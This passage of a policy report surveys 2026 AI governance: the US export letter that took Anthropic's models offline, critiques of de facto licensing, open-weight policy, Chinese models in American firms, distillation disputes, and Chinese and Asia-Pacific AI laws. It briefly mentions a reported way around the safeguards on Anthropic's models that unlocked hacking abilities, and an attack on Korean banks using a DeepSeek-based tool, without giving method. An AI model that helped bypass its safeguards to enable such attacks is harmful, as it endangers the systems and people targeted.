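4. A company that cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones has to shut out everybody until BIS makes exceptions or withdraws the letter.

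This happened to Anthropic on 12 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Mayer Brown, says an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. People who used it could access the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* names Amazon as the apparent source of the warning.

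Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter that required a licence for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It disabled both models for all its customers.

Lutnick could then decide who got the models back. On 26 June, he removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the organisations were American and that they run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The models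 had been offline for 18 days.

### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such exports, but knew of no precedent for applying the second provision to the whole world. As a result, Japanese and Australian citizens, for example, lost access to the models even though the provision was written for other countries.

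Lawyers also disagreed about whether a model's answer to a question is an export, since the user receives text but not the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

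The department's best argument may be that selling a model's answers can be much like handing over the technology, because a customer with enough answers could use them to train a copy of the model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

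One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which makes it less likely that a court will decide the question. BIS could still send a similar letter to another company.

### Why critics call it a licensing system

OpenAI did not receive such a letter before it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It previewed the model to the government and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work towards a full release. Axios reported that the administration gave the "green light" for a full release on 8 July.

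In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner objects mainly to the secrecy. Without public rules, an administration could favour a company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review, and would apply the same safeguards to restrictions on open-weight models.

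Other critics objected to the lack of a standard. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the export letter "standardless" and said it was based on disputed technical facts. Transformer called the outcome the worst kind of licensing because the government acted after the release and without a formal test. Neither objection rules out government control. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, provided the law protects companies from arbitrary decisions.

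A White House official told CNBC in July that the administration does not give approvals for companies' model releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, two people familiar with the matter said the government had begun to decide which companies and organisations get early access, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Both accounts could be true, since the government can decide who uses a model first without formally approving its general release.

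### Why open models are outside the framework

The administration showed its voluntary framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Sources described the contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition. During the review period, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits employee access and records who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

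An American company could therefore publish the weights of a dangerous model without any review, while a competitor with an equally capable closed model is expected to give the government 30 days to review it. This is the wrong way round for security, since only the developer of the closed model can withdraw it later.

The exclusion makes more sense as economic policy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration feared market dominance by a few closed companies more than Chinese competition. Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on the framework, and Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing does not show that Nvidia obtained the exclusion. The administration could still add open models later, according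 to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

A voluntary scheme would do little about Chinese models, because companies cooperate with it out of a desire for good relations with the American government. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

Export law might apply to an American open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights. Afterward, an exemption for widely distributed software probably applies. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, unlike answering their questions. BIS would therefore have a stronger case for stopping an American company from publishing weights than it had for blocking Fable 5.

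The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed some direct controls on model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation". Any new control would face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

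### Chinese models in American companies

American restrictions on Chinese AI began with government devices. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state-owned devices in January 2025, and other states followed. Banning the app doesn't necessarily stop an agency from running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines.

The administration has considered wider measures. In 2025, it discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, Axios reported. The order could have had a large effect because most users of the largest models depend on hosting companies, which the government can regulate.

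Officials also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Z.ai is already on the list, but people in the United States can still download its GLM models because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any developer over distillation by mid-October 2026. It describes the American response as a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors.

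On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them, an assistant for guests and hosts, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

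The chairmen compared these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar products. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee argued that models could be harder to deal with, because a company can rename one and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) had warned in June that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party influence and spreads security weaknesses even if nobody in Beijing does anything.

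The comparison with Huawei has limits. Alibaba cannot switch off the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. The chairmen estimated that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing Huawei's equipment took years. Their argument is stronger for future versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that has built its products around one family of models may have to pay for the next version or fall behind.

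The chairmen also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case supports their warning about what published models can do, but an American ban on using Chinese models would not have stopped a criminal who had already downloaded one.

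Among their 12 recommendations, the chairmen called for an American open-weight programme, a bill of materials for AI, and systematic testing of Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also wanted to bar those models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries.

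### The chip rule of November 2026

American chip controls are meant to limit the models that China can build in future. The AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement, including location checks on advanced chips. But Chinese developers could avoid the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad, where they used Nvidia's chips without importing them.

A rule in force since 19 November restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). For example, a data centre in Malaysia that rented much of its capacity to Moonshot would probably need a licence. Because the licence applies to the chip, BIS does not have to show that remote computing is itself an export. Having to show this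 was the weak point of its letter to Anthropic.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. Lawfare's article is more sceptical about chip controls in general, arguing that three years of restrictions did not produce a lasting Chinese lag and may even have helped China catch up. The short lag of Chinese models is consistent with this, but nobody knows how long it would have been without the controls.

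### The dispute over distillation

American accusations of unauthorised distillation go back to DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says OpenAI reportedly found evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Later in 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that unlawful distillation by DeepSeek was "highly likely". In November 2026, the two chairmen wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models.

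Companies have done more about distillation than the government. Zhou wrote that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts and introduced new defences. One of them prevents users from editing the history of a conversation, because such edits can expose the model's reasoning. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and most of the public evidence comes from American companies and politicians.

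The dispute has some practical importance for the open-source clause, because governments can disagree about whether a model trained on Claude's answers without permission meets the clause's intellectual property condition. The developer of such a model does not copy Claude's weights or code, and American copyright law does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Anthropic might have a better case for breach of its terms of service, or for fraud if someone opened accounts under false names, but neither claim is based on an intellectual property right. A claim of stolen trade secrets would fit the condition better, though a company would have to explain how answers it sells to the public can be secret.

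Distillation is also a normal technique when the owner of the larger model allows it, as with AI Singapore's SEA-LION. To apply the condition, a government would need to know which models a developer had used and on what terms, and few developers publish this.

### Which measures apply to published weights

The American government can still regulate who uses or hosts a model in the United States after its weights are public. But most of its measures apply before that point, and control access to closed models or to the computing power developers need for training.

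| Measure | What it controls | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Closed models before release | None |
| "Is informed" letter | Exports by one company | Very little, because the regulations exempt widely distributed software |
| Entity List | Mainly supplies to a foreign company | Does not stop downloads |
| Ban on an app | Use of the developer's service on official devices | None, unless the ban also names the weights |
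| Limits on federal contractors and critical infrastructure (proposed) | Use of Chinese models | Would apply to every copy these organisations run |
| Liability for hosting companies (considered in 2025) | Hosting of Chinese models | Would apply to copies hosted by American companies |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Computing power for Chinese companies | None, but may delay new models |
| Defences against distillation | Access to closed American models | None, but may weaken new models |

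The two measures that would affect published weights most are still proposals.

### How the restrictions helped Chinese developers

Chinese developers of open-source AI greeted the withdrawal of Anthropic's models with "delight", according to Eye on AI's *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), while in Europe it caused panic about depending on American technology. Xinhua reported the end of the restrictions in a few neutral sentences. Chinese developers hardly needed an official argument, because customers in every other country had just seen that Washington could cut off a closed American model within hours.

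That was awkward for the American export programme, which asks allies to build on American technology. A ministry in another country that had put Fable 5 into a public service would have lost access to the model for 18 days without warning, while one that ran Qwen on its own servers would have been unaffected. American open-weight models would offer the same protection, which is probably the strongest practical argument for the Action Plan's support for them.

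The advantage lasts only as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their best models. The House chairmen noted that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

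## How China promotes open models and restricts AI

The Chinese government encourages companies to publish AI models, and the leading developers kept doing so throughout 2026. The government also controls what chatbots may tell people in China. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register before they export advanced AI technology. A draft rule published the same day would require export licences for the largest models, but developers that publish a model's weights would get its licence automatically.

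### Open source in China's plans

Chinese planners supported open source before today's chatbots existed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing software and technical advances in general. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 encouraged companies to open up their software code and hardware designs.

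In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The plan called for open-source communities that bring together models, tools and datasets, and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. Two months later, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for AI Plus to be carried out in full.

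China also published an action plan on global AI governance in July 2025. It proposed cross-border open-source communities, reliable and secure platforms for them, and technical security guidelines. The plan linked open source with security a year before the ministers did in Chengdu. It favoured the free movement of non-sensitive technical resources, so each government could still decide what to withhold.

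Xi Jinping, China's leader, again called for openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, six days before the Chengdu meeting. Webster disagrees with some observers who took this as a full endorsement of open-weight models, because Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended the speech by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both open models and control, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

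### What China offered its neighbours

At the Chengdu meeting, which he chaired, Li Lecheng called for cooperation in open-source technologies, CCPIT reported. China also announced 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over the next five years, according to Xinhua. That is about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, so any one APEC economy will probably get few.

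At the forum the next day, China announced plans for a centre in Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen, to promote APEC cooperation on moving data across borders. The centre would study policy, help economies align their rules and offer services to businesses.

Neither offer includes security tests for models. Wei Wei, an official from Li's ministry, came closer to the subject of the open-source clause by promising to work with APEC economies on standards, risk monitoring and emergency response. A shared emergency channel could help if somebody found a backdoor in a widely used model, but Xinhua did not report how it would work.

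China is also building its own organisation outside APEC. Xi promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to APEC's leaders in Gyeongju in 2025 and described AI as a "public good for the international community", according to TechInformed. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

Members may get easier access to Chinese technology. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised extra support for exports that members need for training, technology sharing and common rules. An APEC economy that has not joined might wait longer for advanced Chinese technology, unless the developer has already published it.

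### What companies and the state gain from free models

Webster describes how publishing models benefits Chinese start-ups. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 showed that publishing a good model attracts attention, which helps a young company find investors and staff. Publication also helps a developer that is short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, because other companies can serve some of its users while it trains its next model.

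Large companies such as Alibaba can profit differently, by selling cloud computing. People who build products on Qwen may later rent Alibaba's servers to run them.

The Chinese state gains influence and prestige from open models. DeepSeek's model showed that China was closer to the leading American developers than most people had thought, and companies around the world use Qwen in their daily work. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models might view China more favorably. Cheap models also put pressure on American competitors to lower their prices.

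Companies may need some of these benefits less as they grow. A well-known developer no longer has to give away its best model to attract attention, and its investors will eventually expect revenue. DeepSeek reportedly raised 15 billion dollars in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The state's interest in foreign influence lasts longer, but the state relies on companies that have to pay to train the models.

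### What a developer must do before launching a chatbot in China

Interim measures in force since August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in 2024. A developer that wants to launch a chatbot has to go through four stages:

1. **Check the training data.** The developer must use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Its staff inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them have to be acceptable.
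2. **Assess the model's security.** The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, which range from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.
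3. **File the model.** The developer sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which passes them to the national office. This applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The filing works much like a licence, because a developer waits for approval before it launches.
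4. **Label and monitor the output.** The company has to stop illegal content when it finds it and handle complaints. Since September 2025, it has also had to mark AI-generated content, with a label that people can see and another in the file's hidden data.

A company that builds an app on a model that someone else has filed usually goes through a shorter registration with its local office.

These tests measure whether a model's answers are acceptable to the authorities, not how well the model resists attacks, so a chatbot could pass and still be easy to hijack. A ministry in another APEC economy would need separate evidence that the model is secure against attack.

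### Whether the rules cover published weights

The interim measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that only uploads its weights to Hugging Face is probably exempt, because it supplies files and others run the service. This is an interpretation, since the measures do not mention weights.

If a developer in Hangzhou only publishes a model's weights and a company in Shanghai uses them for a public chatbot, the Shanghai company has to complete the filing. If a bank in Jakarta uses them for a chatbot for Indonesian customers, the Chinese measures do not apply to the bank.

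The main developers have good reason to prepare their models for the Chinese rules anyway. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all run chatbots in China. Under the 2024 technical document, companies that build on someone else's model were also to choose one on file with the authorities, so a developer with Chinese customers benefits from filing.

The content rules can therefore affect foreign users through the weights. Webster notes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built in. This may help explain why Kimi K2 Thinking, when CAISI tested it, agreed with Communist Party talking points more often in Chinese than in other languages. The bank in Jakarta would get that behaviour when it downloaded the model, but the measures give it no right to see the developer's test results.

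### The safety framework and the Cybersecurity Law

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* deals with open models more directly than the interim measures do. China's national cyber emergency centre and its partners published it in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance. They warned that a fault in a foundation model can pass into the models built on it, and that criminals can use open models to make harmful ones.

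The framework is guidance, and a developer can publish a model without following it. It treats openness as something to manage and does not recommend ending open releases. A government could use it to help turn "strong security assurance" into a list of checks, but would have to decide for itself what counts as passing.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but much less specific. A new article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical standards, risk monitoring and security supervision. It does not mention open source or set out which tests developers should run before publishing weights.

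### The export rules of October 2026

Twelve weeks after the Chengdu meeting, China's commerce and science ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The notice combines a binding rule with a draft for public comment.

The binding rule took effect on 16 October. A company has to register on a government website before it exports any of 40 listed technologies, 23 of which concern AI. It must name the recipient, country, technology, purpose and expected price. The rule also covers exports already under way, and it lasts until the ministries put a revised catalogue of banned and restricted exports into force. According to the ministry's answers to questions, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

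The draft, whose comment period ended on 15 November, would add the 40 technologies to that catalogue. For large models, the restrictions would cover the weights, the source code and other core parts, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). They would apply to models with at least 2 trillion weights and to any model that ranks among the world's top ten in tests. ChinaTechNews reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave a further criterion of more than 10²⁶ calculations during training.

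According to the account, China would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", a legal term for data that concerns national security, the foundations of the economy or major public interests. It would restrict models trained on the less sensitive category of "important data", whatever their size.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the size limit. Under the draft, the treatment of such a model would depend on how it reaches foreign users:

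| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's app, website or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On a foreign customer's servers, without publication | Export licence needed |
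| As a copy of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry said an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it notifies the government. It did not mention any security test that a developer would have to pass first. The government would therefore learn who is publishing an advanced model, but users would get no evidence that the model is secure.

The ministry said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The treatment of open releases is odd given those aims. A developer would need a full licence to install a large model for one known customer abroad, but would get an automatic licence to give the same model to everybody. The American framework has a similar gap. Both governments seem to value the spread of their own companies' models enough to accept some of the risk.

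Hacking technology could become an exception. The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies, including AI that generates malicious code and changes its form. The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to do. In its published answers, the ministry did not explain whether a general model with these skills would count as one of the listed technologies. If it did, publishing a model that builds attacks might be illegal, while one that only finds flaws could still qualify for an automatic licence.

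The registration rule does not appear to have stopped open releases so far. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

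According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry called the revision routine because it has adjusted the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and denied that the revision targets any country. Yuyuan Tantian, however, contrasted the Chinese approach with American restrictions and told companies they could keep selling their services as usual.

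### What came of the reports in July

Foreign users had reason to expect stricter controls. In July, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. The officials had discussed the idea with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The risk consultancy RANE (2026) noted that the limits might cover both open and closed models.

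Later that month, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation, only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes other ideas, including closer supervision of foreign takeovers and a ban on using foreign manufacturers to make advanced chips designed in China.

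The October documents show which of these ideas the ministries took up:

| Idea reported in July | What the ministries published in October |
|---|---|
| Limits on exporting the best models | Draft licences, automatic for open-source releases |
| Registration | In force for the listed technologies |
| Keeping the most capable models in China | No general ban, but a draft ban on models trained on core data |
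| Closer supervision of foreign takeovers | Registration when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner |
| A ban on making Chinese-designed chips abroad | Draft automatic licences for making chips abroad |
| Leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence | Not covered |
| Limits on funding for AI start-ups | Not covered |

The takeover rule is already binding and could affect a start-up that wants to sell itself to a foreign company. The start-up has to register the technology involved, but the notice does not require approval at that stage. On chips, the ministries went in the opposite direction from the reported ban. Yuyuan Tantian, citing lawyers who took part in the consultations, said officials had changed some of the controls after companies raised concerns.

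Reports about travel also rest on unnamed sources. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal confidential information. The October notice deals with technology and does not restrict travel.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing has not cut off the supply of open models but has made clear that it can. The draft supports this reading because it still requires a licence, even if an automatic one, and the ministry has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology changes. The ministry could later require a full review for open releases above a certain level. It could also raise the size limit, and it says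 it will remove technology from the list once that technology is no longer advanced.

Developers have shown little sign of retreating from open releases so far in 2026. Webster counts DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 among the models released openly. He reasons that the government could have stopped these releases and must have found the risk acceptable. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 after a short delay. Alibaba continued to publish Qwen models, including those AI Singapore used for SEA-LION.

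Webster thinks it unlikely that the Communist Party will end open releases to keep dissidents from using the models against it, though some people expect this. The most capable models need hardware worth millions of dollars, and a group that ran one privately would still have to get its messages past the authorities, who already check people's identities online and monitor the platforms that reach large audiences.

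He takes the danger of cyberattacks on China more seriously. When he wrote in August, the American and British governments had recently rated Kimi K3's hacking ability well below that of the best American models, so the Chinese government may have seen little danger in its publication. The Chinese government did not prevent the release of the stronger GLM-5.3 eight days later either, but in October it included two kinds of AI hacking technology in its draft. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, had already described growing concern in Beijing about the cyber capabilities of Chinese models. If someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on a Chinese power company, that would probably strengthen the case for not releasing the next model's weights.

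Companies could also decide, without a government order, to stop publishing model weights. In 2025, Alibaba offered its flagship, Qwen3-Max, only as a service while it published the weights of smaller models. If other developers did the same, foreign users could still download Chinese models, but not the best ones. They might find it hard to tell whether a developer had withheld its weights to earn more money or because officials had asked it to.

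## What other Asia-Pacific governments require of AI

Outside the United States and China, only some Asia-Pacific governments are tightening control of AI while publicly championing open-source development. The News International, in its report on the Chengdu meeting, said this of governments across the region. Viet Nam has a strict AI law, in force since March 2026. South Korea has a similar law but is holding back most of its fines. Japan and Taiwan passed laws that don't fine companies, and Australia dropped a plan for binding rules. None of these governments appears to require a downloadable model to pass a security test before a public body can use it.

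### Nine economies compared

The nine economies below differ most in whether their rules bind companies. An AI law can impose duties backed by fines, or it can mainly instruct the government.

| Economy | Binding AI rules | Enforcement | Open models | Promotion | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, since 22 January 2026 | Science ministry; fines up to 30 million won, mostly deferred | No separate article | Priority in public purchasing, national models, shared data | November 2026 |
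| Viet Nam | AI law, since 1 March 2026 | Science ministry; can suspend systems; fines left to decrees | Promoted but not exempt | Development fund, public computing power, vouchers | August 2026 |
| Japan | AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025 | Government can investigate and advise; no fines | No separate rules | National AI plan | Early 2026 |
| Chinese Taipei (Taiwan) | AI Basic Act, since January 2026, mainly for government | No fines for companies | No separate rules | Publicly funded TAIDE models | January 2026 |
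| Singapore | No general AI law | Voluntary guidelines and tests | Publicly funded SEA-LION models | Guides to AI for small firms | Early 2026 |
| Australia | No general AI law | Existing laws, such as consumer and privacy law | No separate rules | National AI plan, safety institute | Early 2026 |
| Indonesia | No general AI law | Ministry can block online services | No separate rules | National AI roadmap in preparation | Early 2026 |
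| Malaysia | No general AI law; export permits for American AI chips | Regulator can act against online services | No separate rules | National AI office | Early 2026 |
| Thailand | No general AI law; draft in preparation | Existing laws | No separate rules | National AI strategy | Early 2026 |

### Viet Nam's checks before launch

Viet Nam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025. The law sorts systems into three levels of risk, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or national security. Medium-risk systems could mislead users who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All others are low-risk.

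Suppose a company in Hanoi downloads Alibaba's Qwen, fine-tunes it on medical texts and sells it to hospitals as an assistant for doctors. It would have to go through several stages:

1. The company classifies the system itself. A medical assistant could injure patients, so it is probably high-risk, although the prime minister issues the official list.
2. It prepares a file explaining the classification and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national website.
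3. It obtains a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. For some systems on the prime minister's list, a registered outside organisation has to do this. For the others, the company can assess its own system.
4. After the launch, the hospital monitors the system and reports serious incidents. The ministry inspects high-risk systems periodically and can order their suspension or recall.

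The law promotes the development and use of open-source code to make the country more independent and secure, but it does not exempt open-source models from these stages. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and directly controls its training data or weights counts as a developer. Anyone who puts a system into use under their own name is a provider, even if someone else built it. The Hanoi company would be both. A ministry that ran an unmodified copy of Qwen as its own chatbot would also be a provider and would take on the duties that a commercial supplier would otherwise have.

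It is less clear whether the law covers Alibaba. It applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Viet Nam, but does not specify whether publishing weights on a foreign website counts as taking part.

Some of the duties are hard to meet with a downloaded model. During an inspection, organisations must hand over relevant training data, but the Hanoi company would have only the medical texts it added. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. The company could shut down its own service, but neither it nor Alibaba could recall other copies of Qwen.

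The compensation rules also make a free model riskier than it looks. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it, in this case the hospital, pays the victim first. The hospital can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. Open-weight licences commonly disclaim liability, as AI Singapore's does for SEA-LION, so the hospital would have a better chance of recovering the money from the Hanoi company than from the original developer. If the hospital or the company is at fault for letting an attacker into the system, it shares the liability. Both therefore have a financial reason to test the model before using it.

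However, the law does not specify a security test. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make sure people can intervene. The law says in general terms that everyone involved is responsible for security, but it does not mention backdoors, hijacking or the removal of safeguards. The government could add tests for these through technical standards, which conformity assessments must follow where they exist.

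Viet Nam is still issuing the detailed rules under its law. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists two measures so far. A decree that took effect on 1 May 2026 applies to both foreign and Vietnamese companies, and a prime ministerial decision, with transitional periods, has been in force since 15 August. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Both deadlines fall in the year Viet Nam hosts APEC.

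### South Korea's postponed penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide for exporters, describes three sets of duties. Companies that offer generative AI have to tell users about it and label the output. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights, have to manage its risks, explain its results and keep it under human oversight. Developers of the largest models have to identify and reduce those models' risks.

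High-impact AI includes AI used for loan decisions, recruitment and medical care. CSET's translation of the original Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add other uses by presidential decree.

According to Digital Today, the duty for the largest models applies only to a model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and can affect people's rights broadly. A Chinese state media account reported the same computing threshold for China's draft export controls. The threshold doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so a capable open-weight model trained with less computing power would be exempt, even though nobody could withdraw the model.

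The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, which is trivial for a large AI company. The science ministry is deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials say they may extend this grace period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Before the Act took effect, an analysis from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, argued that the government had designed it to have little force. It quoted ministry documents comparing the grace period's effect to a "regulatory moratorium". The government had also added the word "Strategy" to the name of its National AI Committee, which the analysis took as a sign that economic growth mattered more than oversight.

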